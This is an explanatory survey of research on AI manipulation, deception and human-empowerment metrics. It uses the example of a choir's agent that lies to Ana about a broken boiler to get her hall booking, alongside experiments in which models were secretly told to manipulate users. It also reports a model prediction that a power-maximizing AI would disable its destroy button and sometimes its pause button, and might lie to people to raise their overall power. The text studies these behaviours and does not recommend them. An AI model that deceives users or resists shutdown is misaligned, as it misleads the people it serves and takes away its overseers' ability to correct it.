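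*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The false heating story is covert because Ana takes it for news about the building, but a letter that begins by saying the choir would like her date is not. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. If the person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when the person accepts it and coercion when the person doesn't.

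*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two together too closely. It is also unclear what the person has to be unaware of for influence to count as covert. Ana might know that an AI wrote to her but not why it chose its argument. Asking people afterwards whether a system influenced them is unreliable, because the question can prompt them to say yes.

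A recommender that gets someone addicted to social media meets the criterion of *harm*. Making organ donation the default on a form is a harder case. It greatly raises registrations, partly because people don't bother to change a default, and many would call it beneficial. Others say that bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm. One proposed test is whether the person would have been better off overall without the action. Applying this test to a change in someone's politics requires a view about which politics are better.

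Truth isn't one of the four. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and note that true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone who wants you to miss a flight could tell you about recent plane crashes. The choir's agent could manipulate Ana in the same way by giving her accurate reports of boiler accidents in old halls, so route C avoids manipulation only if the agent is fair in choosing which true reasons to give.

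### Ana's belief in a causal diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) made the first criterion precise enough to check on a causal influence diagram. In the choir's diagram, the agent's letter to Ana affects the agent's utility through her belief.

The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U, with X as it would be under a different decision] ≠ E[U]

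On the left-hand side, the agent makes its actual decision, but X alone takes the value it would have had if the agent had decided otherwise. If this changes the agent's expected utility U, the agent gets some of its utility through X.

In the earlier Markov decision process, writing to Ana and renting another hall if she refused earned 8.95 on average. If the agent sends the letter but her belief stays as it would have been without one, she gives up the hall with probability 0.05, and the average falls to 7.15 (0.05 × 10 plus 0.95 × 7). The agent therefore has a control incentive over her belief. The incentive is the same whether the letter gives the true reasons or the false heating story, because the figures are the same in both cases.

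Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a path from the decision through X to the utility. A designer can therefore look for the risk before knowing any numbers, but whether the incentive is present depends on those numbers. If the agent can also alter the booking database, which earned 10, its best policy no longer involves Ana, and it has no incentive to change her belief. An agent may therefore lack this incentive only because it has found a way to ignore her.

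### Delicate variables

If the problem is that the agent gains reward along a causal path through Ana, one remedy is to stop it from counting that gain. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of the world into a *delicate* part and the rest. A variable is delicate if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and an agent could easily push it somewhere bad. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A *path-specific objective* credits the agent only with effects on its reward that don't run through delicate variables. To calculate it, the designer sets each delicate variable to an estimate of its natural value, which is the value it would have had if the agent had taken some default action.

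In their small demonstration, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing them then gains it nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, and its objective gives it no reason to pull them out.

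In the choir example, the designers could mark Ana's belief as delicate. The agent would then score every letter as if she had never read it, so the agent would gain nothing from either the lie or the true reasons.

The method lets people decide which variables to mark as delicate. In a simulated recommender system, Farquhar and colleagues marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform. They assumed that trying to change people's tastes is wrong but that winning loyalty with good service is fine. Some of the delicate variables they suggest are outside people's minds, such as the market price of an asset or the physical device that computes an agent's reward. The distinction between delicate and ordinary variables therefore doesn't match the distinction between people and things, although a designer could choose to make it match.

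A recommender can change people's preferences even without an incentive to do so. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in simulated users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But the users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only for *stable* variables, meaning those that an agent is unlikely to damage if it has no motive to change them. They don't know how to prove that a variable is stable.

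### A definition of deception

A narrower definition could pick out the lie and leave the honest letter alone. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues have defined deception for *causal games*, which extend causal influence diagrams to several agents. In the version given by Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, agent S deceives agent T about a statement if

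1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the statement, and it is false;
3. S does not believe it.

The definitions of belief and intention refer only to behaviour, so they can apply to software. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have been willing to follow a different policy had the outcome been certain anyway.

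The heating story meets all three conditions. First, the agent lies to get Ana to move, and wouldn't need to lie if she were certain to move anyway. Second, Ana acts as she would if she had seen a broken boiler, and she would have kept the hall if she had seen a working one. Third, the agent doesn't believe the story. This third condition would hold even if the agent had never checked the boiler, because an agent that tells the same story whatever the boiler's condition doesn't believe it in the required sense. But if the agent turns the boiler off before telling the story, the story is true and the definition no longer applies.

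On this definition, an agent can deceive through its actions alone. In the paper's main example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and chooses whether to defend its position or retreat. Its opponent sees the choice but not the army's strength, and wants to attack only a weak army. The army scores 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak army is retreating. A weak army that retreats gets attacked and scores 1. If it defends instead, it deceives the opponent into taking it for a strong army, so it avoids the attack and scores 2.

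Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of training the army to be honest. The first, a path-specific objective, worked because it excluded any benefit from the opponent's decision from the army's reward. In a second game, an adviser could score only by influencing another player's guess at a number, and sometimes scored more by misleading that player. The path-specific objective removed the reward for good and bad advice alike, so this adviser had nothing to learn from. The second method, a *shield*, checks each proposed policy for deception in every possible situation and rejects any that fails. The adviser trained with a shield learned to give honest advice. Checking every situation is possible in a game with six situations, but would be much harder in a conversation.

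### What would people have wanted anyway?

A preference can't be true or false the way a belief about a boiler can. If Ana comes to prefer Sundays after a month of messages from the choir's agent, we can't call her mistaken. To say how much the agent changed her, we have to compare her with the person she would have become without it. This is the baseline problem of impact penalties, applied to what a person wants.

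In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) judge a recommender's influence against *natural preference shifts*, the changes in people's preferences that would have occurred without it. They call using people's initial preferences as the baseline very crude, because tastes change all the time and it would flag every change. The researchers approximate natural shifts, which nobody can observe directly, with a recommender that chooses content at random. In their simulation, a recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. On their measure, which also counts engagement under the natural preferences, it did 35% worse than a short-sighted recommender, which in turn did 40% worse than a recommender with a penalty for unnatural shifts.

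What would happen naturally isn't necessarily good, though, since some users might have become more polarized without the recommender. "Without the recommender" is also unclear, because the alternative could be a feed in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI should aim for when it can change what a person wants. They extend the Markov decision process so that the reward function can change along with the person's state of mind. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one +100. An AI that maximizes the ratings Bob gives at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though he would never have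 wanted this beforehand.

They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
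| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have become without the AI | Gives no credit for improving on that person |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, with the AI planning only one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
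| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become must find the AI at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. For Bob, the last objective permits only inaction, because his two selves disagree about everything the AI could do. They also point out that it may not be possible to tell from the mathematics alone which objective is right, because a different story with the same structure can make the influence look desirable. Bob's numbers could also describe a man who hates running until a coach gets him started. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

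### Do manipulative tactics work better?

These definitions matter partly because how far people change their minds doesn't show whether they were manipulated. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the link between the two with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens someone's capacity to reason. They consider the process always harmful, because it disrespects the person's deliberation, and think the outcome may be harmful too.

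The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example about a policy or which of two invented investment funds they preferred. About a third then read a set of cards arguing for one side. The others discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the rest. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

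Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses when the first model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't.

More tactics often made no detectable difference to the outcome. In public policy, talking to the model changed people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, but the two kinds of conversation didn't differ significantly. In finance, the instruction to manipulate made the model more effective only at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. It had more effect in health, where it led more people to switch sides. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move the model's way, while those whose conversations disparaged other groups were more likely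 to. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

The comparison with the cards doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, since a conversation differs from a card in many ways. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is better evidence, and it suggests that the result doesn't show whether the method was manipulative. A rule against manipulation that applied only when someone's mind changed a lot would miss many attempts.

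Falsehood can also be as persuasive as truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model substantially raised belief when it argued for the theory and substantially lowered it when it argued against, with no consistent advantage for the truth. However, debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. So it's plausible, as the choir example supposes, that a lie and an honest reason would be equally likely to move Ana.

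### Eight weeks of covert argument

Whether influence is hidden doesn't predict the size of its effect either. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they split the users into three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups kept using the unmodified chatbot for another eight weeks, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

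| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Median number of words about the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 1-point change is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The change on the full attitude scale is barely detectable.

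The experiment doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker, because the covert group also encountered the argument less often. The chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to bring up economic topics. Among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A hidden slant had more effect in an earlier week, when the researchers paid users to talk about social media. A chatbot secretly instructed to present social media favourably moved their opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which about 0.10 remained three weeks later.

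The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, so the persuasion wasn't completely hidden. Velez and colleagues expect that a company would become easier to detect if it argued more often or more forcefully to get larger effects.

A regulator that forbade covert influence would ban the chatbot that barely moved anyone and allow the one that moved people by 21 points. Judging by the size of the effect would reverse those decisions, but it could also lead the regulator to forbid very good honest argument. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems beat championship debaters, apparently because they could supply more information faster.

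### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

Several AI developers refer to manipulation in their published documents, and the EU has made some of it illegal. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

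The EU AI Act's wording uses some of the four criteria but doesn't mention incentives. The word "purposefully" brings in intent, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written about the draft, interprets it as separating systematic manipulation from accidental manipulation. But a distorting effect is enough even if nobody intended it. Subliminal techniques are covert by nature, but the text doesn't require manipulative or deceptive techniques to be hidden. The condition that people take a decision they "would not otherwise have taken" is close to Dahl's definition of power over someone. An honest argument can meet that condition as well as a lie can, so the clause about informed decisions is needed to distinguish them.

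Harm matters more in the Act than in most of the research definitions. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, and they think tests before release should also count attempts to manipulate that don't cause it. The false heating story is a deceptive technique that leaves Ana less able to make an informed decision, but moving a chess club is unlikely to count as significant harm. The same message might be illegal if she had booked the hall for a vaccination clinic.

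### Routes C to F

The table applies the tests to the four routes that depend on Ana's decision, assuming that the agent states its true reasons fairly and reserves the parking to get her to move.

| Test | C. True reasons | D. False heating story | E. £200 | F. Reserve the parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to change her choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
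| Covertness | No | Yes | No | Only if she can't tell who reserved the spaces, or why |
| Harm to her | Unlikely | Yes, though small | Unlikely, since she prefers the money | Yes, though small |
| Deception | No | Yes | No | Not if all she believes is that the parking is full |
| One of the eight tactics | No | Unclear, since plain lying isn't on the list | No | No message to search |
| Article 5(1)(a) | No | Only if the harm is significant | No | Probably not |

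Incentive and intent are present in all four columns, so they don't distinguish the lie from the honest letter. The false heating story fails most of the other tests, but reserving the parking passes more of them than it probably should. Ana can't park there, so she has no false belief about it, and her reasoning is sound. Most of these definitions test for a fault in what a person believes or how they reason, but here the agent changed the facts she reasons from.

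If the car park's booking page shows the choir's name, the pressure on Ana is fairly open. If it doesn't, she may assume that there is a fair in town. Suppose she does, and would have complained to the council had she known the truth. Her belief is then false, the agent doesn't share it, and it affects her decision. If the agent was counting on that belief, reserving the parking meets Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, even though the agent never sent her a message.

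One could also call route F coercion. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, which leaves the person's ability to reason intact. That describes Ana's position if most of her members drive. It also describes her position if wedding guests fill the car park, so this definition would need the criterion of intent as well.

Path-specific objectives could solve the parking problem if the designers marked Ana's choice as delicate, instead of only her belief. The agent would then gain nothing from reserving the spaces, just as the agent in the ice-cream example gained nothing from pushing someone into the river. It would also gain nothing from giving Ana true reasons or offering her £200. If the designers also marked the other hall owner's choice as delicate, the agent would have no reason to make that owner an offer either.

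## Would measuring human power separate the two kinds of influence?

Reserving the parking harms Ana by worsening her options, and most definitions of manipulation don't cover that harm. Some researchers therefore measure what people remain able to do, instead of what the AI does to them. A *human power metric* is a formula for how many possible goals a person could attain. An AI could use one as its objective or as a limit on its other tasks.

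### Empowerment

Much of this work starts from *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted one general drive that could stand in for many particular ones, such as a bacterium's search for sugar or a person's search for money. They were partly inspired by the board game Othello, where strategy improved greatly once players began to value having many moves available.

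Counting possible actions isn't enough, because several of them may have the same effect. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat a series of actions as a signal that the agent sends into the world, and what its senses register afterwards as the signal that comes back. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor readings)

Here *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits that the readings carry about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over every probability distribution the agent could use to choose its actions, so empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. A person with four buttons that reliably produce four different results has 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons do the same thing, she has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the results don't depend on which button she presses, she has none.

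Unlike POWER, this formula contains no goals, not even possible ones. It also counts only control that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment.

### Robots that protect a person's options

Salge and Polani (2017) proposed in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that robots could use empowerment instead of verbal rules such as "do no harm", which machines have trouble interpreting. A robot would try to maintain its own empowerment, the empowerment of a nearby human, and the human's influence on what the robot senses. These goals correspond loosely to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws about self-preservation, safety and obedience.

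In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore block the laser and keep out of the person's way, without any instructions about lasers.

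The calculation covers only a short time ahead. Salge and Polani point out that laws often restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, and a robot would have to calculate much further ahead to account for that benefit. The robot also has to identify which part of its surroundings is the human, and what that human can do and perceive.

The same method can measure a robot's influence on a person, by replacing the robot's sensor readings with the person's. This comes closer to isolating influence over people than most of the measures so far, because it counts only effects that reach the person's senses. Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which a companion character maximized this quantity and so stayed close to the player. They generally prefer to maximize the human's influence on the robot, because control of something shared is limited and the robot shouldn't have a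 reason to take it from the human.

As a measure of power over Ana, though, this quantity would count a cold room as well as a message saying the room is cold. True and false messages would score the same if they were equally easy to tell apart. A change to a database would score nothing until Ana perceived a result, such as another group in the hall.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) also applies empowerment to language models, using it to train a coding assistant from existing data. In tests, the assistant suggested code to a simulated programmer, who could accept or reject each suggestion and then add more code. Training for empowerment improved a score that accounts for the effort of checking suggestions and writing code unaided. The test concerns control over a program, so it provides little evidence about an assistant that might influence what the programmer wants to build.

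### Why count goals?

A person can have a lot of empowerment and still be unable to do anything she cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals and three time steps. A robot can connect the person either to a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to every goal, or to controls that let her attain whichever goal she has.

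At each step, the person at the switchboard can flip one of seven switches or do nothing. That makes eight choices, or 3 bits per step and 9 bits over three steps. The useful controls give her only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized her empowerment would give her the switchboard, where she has no chance of attaining any of the goals.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) avoids this by building goals into the measure. A goal is a set of world states in which the person would have what she wants. For each goal *g*, the AI estimates *C(g)*, the chance that she would attain it if she pursued it. The estimate equals 1 if she has already attained the goal. Otherwise it is the expected value of *C(g)* at the next step, multiplied by a discount for delay.

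Her individual score is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all her possible goals. The exponent ζ has to be greater than 1, because Heitzig and Potham want reliable options to count for more than unreliable ones. With ζ at 2, two certain options add up to 2, while four options that each work half the time add up to only 1.

They prefer an exponent of 2 for symmetry. A person who can choose freely among *k* outcomes scores log₂ k. With this exponent, a person who gets one of the *k* outcomes at random, whatever she does, scores −log₂ k.

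The AI never guesses which goal a person has. Heitzig and Potham consider such guesses unreliable, because goals change and the same behaviour can fit several goals. But the AI does need a model of how the person would behave given each goal, including her mistakes, her habits and what she expects other people to do. Her false beliefs can therefore affect this measure of power, though they don't affect empowerment. If somebody swaps the labels on Ana's four buttons without telling her, her empowerment stays the same, because the channel from her actions to the results has the same capacity as before, but she now gets the wrong result every time.

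### Four places for the chess club

Suppose Ana could want the chess club to meet in the town hall, the library, the school or the café, and could get any of these for certain. The table uses an exponent of 2 and no discounting, and counts only these four goals.

| What the AI does | Ana's chance of each goal | Sum of squares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Takes two of the places | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 bit |
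| Lies about the booking deadline, so that half her forms arrive late | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
| Persuades her to want only the town hall | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |

The last row is inferred from the formula, and Heitzig and Potham do not report it. Her score stays at 2 bits because she could still attain any of the goals, which is also why persuasion left her POWER unchanged. The score would fall only if the persuasion also made her worse at pursuing the other goals, for instance because she forgot how to book the library.

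The AI's forecasts of Ana's behaviour wouldn't reflect the change either. An earlier version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), has the AI average over randomly drawn goals when it predicts what people will do, so it would expect Ana to want the café as often as before.

The lie about the deadline lowers her score more than losing two places does, so deception can count as a serious loss of power under this metric. But a faulty booking website that lost half her forms would also leave her with 0 bits, because the score measures how much less she can achieve, not whether anyone deceived her.

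The false story about the heating might not change Ana's score. If her goal were to meet in the town hall, she would presumably stay there despite the cold, so her chance of achieving it would still be 1. The story lowers her score only if the list of goals includes something like "meet in the town hall with the heating on", which she would wrongly give up as impossible. Whether the lie changes her score therefore depends on how finely somebody has described her goals.

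The same choice affects how much each place contributes to Ana's power. With four goals, losing any one of them lowers her power by about 0.42 bits. If the modeller splits the town hall into four goals, one for each way of arranging the tables, losing the hall lowers it by about 1.22 bits and losing the library by only 0.22. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can be distorted and manipulated. They suggest instead treating every possible state of the world as a goal. This removes the separate list, but the modeller still decides how many states to distinguish, as in Thorstad's Dreamland example.

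The formula doesn't include Ana's claim to the town hall. She has three places left and a score of about 1.58 bits whether the agent alters the database or rents the library for the choir, though renting the library seems fair. If she gives up the town hall and gets nothing in return, her score is also 1.58 bits, whether the agent convinced her with true reasons or false ones.

### Protecting the least powerful

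An AI that affects many people has to combine their scores. Heitzig and Potham's formula for everyone's present power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where the sum covers all the people in the model. A person with a low score contributes a large term to the sum, which pulls *P* down. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful.

Suppose ξ is 1, and Ana and the choir's organizer have 2 bits of power each. The sum is 1/4 + 1/4, so *P* is 1 bit. If the AI takes one bit from Ana and gives it to the organizer, the sum rises to 1/2 + 1/8, and *P* falls to about 0.68 bits, even though their scores still add up to 4 bits.

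The protection is strongest for a person's last bit. If both start with 1 bit and Ana drops to 0, no gain for the organizer can offset her loss, because Ana's term alone is as large as both terms were before. With ξ at 2, the same is true even if three other people who started with 1 bit each gain without limit. People with many options get much less protection. In the earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham calculate that taking one of a large number of options from one person can be offset by giving two to somebody equally well off, or five to somebody with twice as many options.

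They admit that this much aversion to inequality might look extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. In the hall case, this aversion would stop the choir's agent from leaving Ana with nowhere to play, however much the choir gained. It would do much less to protect one booking out of many.

The AI's full objective combines *P* over future times, with a preference for power that stays steady and doesn't depend on luck. The AI favours actions that score well but doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham choose this rule partly because they expect their metric to miss some important aspects of power, and an AI that pursued the highest score might damage those aspects.

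### What would such an AI do?

Heitzig and Potham derive four predictions from toy models, each with a single person. In the simplest model, the AI decides how many options to offer someone who makes mistakes. Adding options gives the person more possible goals but makes each one harder to pick correctly. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β and ζ are both 2, the AI would offer about six options. An AI that maximized empowerment would offer as many as it could.

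They also predict that the AI will ask for confirmation. In their example, the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what she wants is about 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises it to about 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the delay and the extra chances of a mistake outweigh the benefit. The AI therefore asks once and then obeys.

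In the third model, an AI never does worse by making a binding promise about how it will act, because a person who knows what to expect can plan better. This result assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that her goals don't depend on whether the AI makes a promise.

The fourth prediction is less reassuring. In most versions of a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the AI leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently deprive the person of its help. It may also disable the pause button if it expects her to press it too often. In a simulation where the AI's help raised a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, the AI left the pause button working only if she had less than about a 1 in 11 chance of pressing it at each opportunity. Unlike an AI under attainable utility preservation, which had a reason to leave its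 off switch alone, this AI has a reason to disable it for the person's sake.

This makes the AI's estimate of its own usefulness very important. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world. An AI that overrated its help would then resist being switched off when people had good reason to switch it off.

Their other predictions are hypotheses that they did not analyze formally. They expect the AI to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and usually to divide resources equally. They think it would be reluctant to give people the means to harm others. It might also gain power for itself by accident, for instance by sharing research findings that only it could understand.

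The most important hypothesis here is that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another when this raises total human power. Suppose Ana and the choir's organizer would each share their equipment only if they thought the other had already done so. If an AI told each of them that the other had, both would share, and both would be able to do more. The metric would reward the AI for these lies, but most of the definitions would classify them as manipulation.

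Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this is undesirable, because it happens only when people gain power overall. They suggest a designer could discourage it by penalizing any gap between what people expect of each other and what the AI expects of them. This penalty would cover a lie about what the organizer will do, but not a lie about the boiler.

The experimental evidence is still slight. In a gridworld, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to increase the power of one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without knowing which square the human wanted to reach. The robot had no way to talk to the human, so the experiment couldn't test whether it would deceive anyone.

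### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant usually works for a particular person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects other people. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant in gridworlds of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to help the user, and the researchers then measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened next. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions had less effect than they did with an assistant that acted at random.

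One assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Each objective was tested at four levels of ability, with 100 random layouts per level. The table shows how often the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant could do | Maximized the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
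| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More ability didn't always make the assistant worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident. They think the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random, so it gained less from holding them still.

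The assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another didn't move a box that had trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, since moving it would not have helped the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes free the bystander, so the figures include failures to help as well as harm.

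The assistant reduced the bystanders' influence both by moving boxes and by freezing the bystanders directly, and the measure expresses both losses in bits. The choir's agent reserving the parking is much like the assistant moving boxes. Here the measure does better than the tests for manipulation, because it would count Ana's loss even if the agent had never heard of her.

Yang and colleagues use a variant of empowerment based on how people actually behave, instead of the maximum over everything they could do. Ana would have 2 bits if she chose each of the four places equally often and always got her choice. If an AI persuaded her to choose the town hall every time, she would have 0 bits, because her actions would no longer vary. A change in what someone wants can therefore change the result. But Ana would also have 0 bits if she had decided for herself that she liked the town hall best.

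As a remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to maximize the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. This significantly lowered the user's reward. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight but say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more weight to whoever had less power.

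### Who is in the sum?

The joint objective protects a bystander only if the AI's model includes them. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts as human when an AI affects very large populations, and mistakes about this can greatly change the result of their formula. Omitting the people with the least power, who most need protection, raises the aggregate most. Suppose three people have 2, 2 and 0 bits of power. With ξ at 1, their aggregate power is about −0.58 bits. If the AI's model leaves out the third person, the aggregate rises to 1 bit, though nobody is better off.

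Heitzig and Potham also leave open how to treat people's power over each other. As with POWER, a caretaker who does whatever Ana asks can raise her score just as a reliable machine would. The caretaker's own score falls only if obeying her makes his possible goals harder to attain. The formula doesn't show that part of Ana's power is power over him. An AI could therefore raise a weak person's score by making someone else more obedient, if that other person lost little power by obeying. Heitzig and Potham call for studying such effects further, with both game theory and experiments with people.

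### Should the metric count what people actually want?

The four-goal example suggests giving more weight to the goals a person really has. Heitzig and Potham mention a version in which the AI gradually learns these goals and replaces the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal. They present it as a middle ground between an AI that only empowers people and an assistant that tries to do what people want.

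This would make the metric sensitive to changed desires, but it could reward the AI for changing them. If Ana is equally likely to want any of the four places and can get whichever she wants, the weighted average of her squared chances is 1, so her score is 0 bits. If the AI takes two of the places, the average falls to 1/2 and her score falls to −1 bit. The AI could then restore the score to 0 by persuading her to want only the places that are left.

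The original metric gives the AI no such reward, because Ana's score would stay at 1 bit whatever she came to want. This is an advantage if increasing human power is the AI's only objective, but it is less useful when the metric serves only as a limit on an agent with another task. The choir's agent is trying to get the town hall. It could do so by changing what Ana wants, and the metric wouldn't count that influence until she gave up the booking.

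## Can an AI control things without gaining influence over people?

Since most of these measures can't separate influence over people from influence over things, a designer might try the simpler approach of letting the AI manage only things, such as money, computers or parking spaces. This would work only if control of things didn't turn into influence over people. An old argument about property suggests that it often does, and evidence from 2026 shows AI systems turning each into the other.

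### Ownership as power over people

Roman law distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. In *Property and Sovereignty* (1927), the philosopher Morris Cohen argued that *dominium* includes some *imperium*. He says a property right is a relation between an owner and other people with regard to a thing, and its core is the right to exclude them. The law helps a farmer keep everyone else from using his plough, though it doesn't guarantee that he can use it himself. Anyone who wants the plough needs his consent, and a neighbour who can't live without it may have to do what he asks.

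Cohen argues that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings". In one of his examples, Jacob has to work for Laban because he wants Laban's daughters and cattle. A modern tenant doesn't serve the landlord directly, but has to work for somebody to pay the rent, which the landlord can spend on other people's services. Ownership also affects who gets what society produces later. When a court rules that a gas company is entitled to a 6% return on its investment, it assigns the company part of that future output. Cohen doesn't think this counts against private property, since civilized life may need some compulsion, but he wants people to judge property law by the same ethical standards as government.

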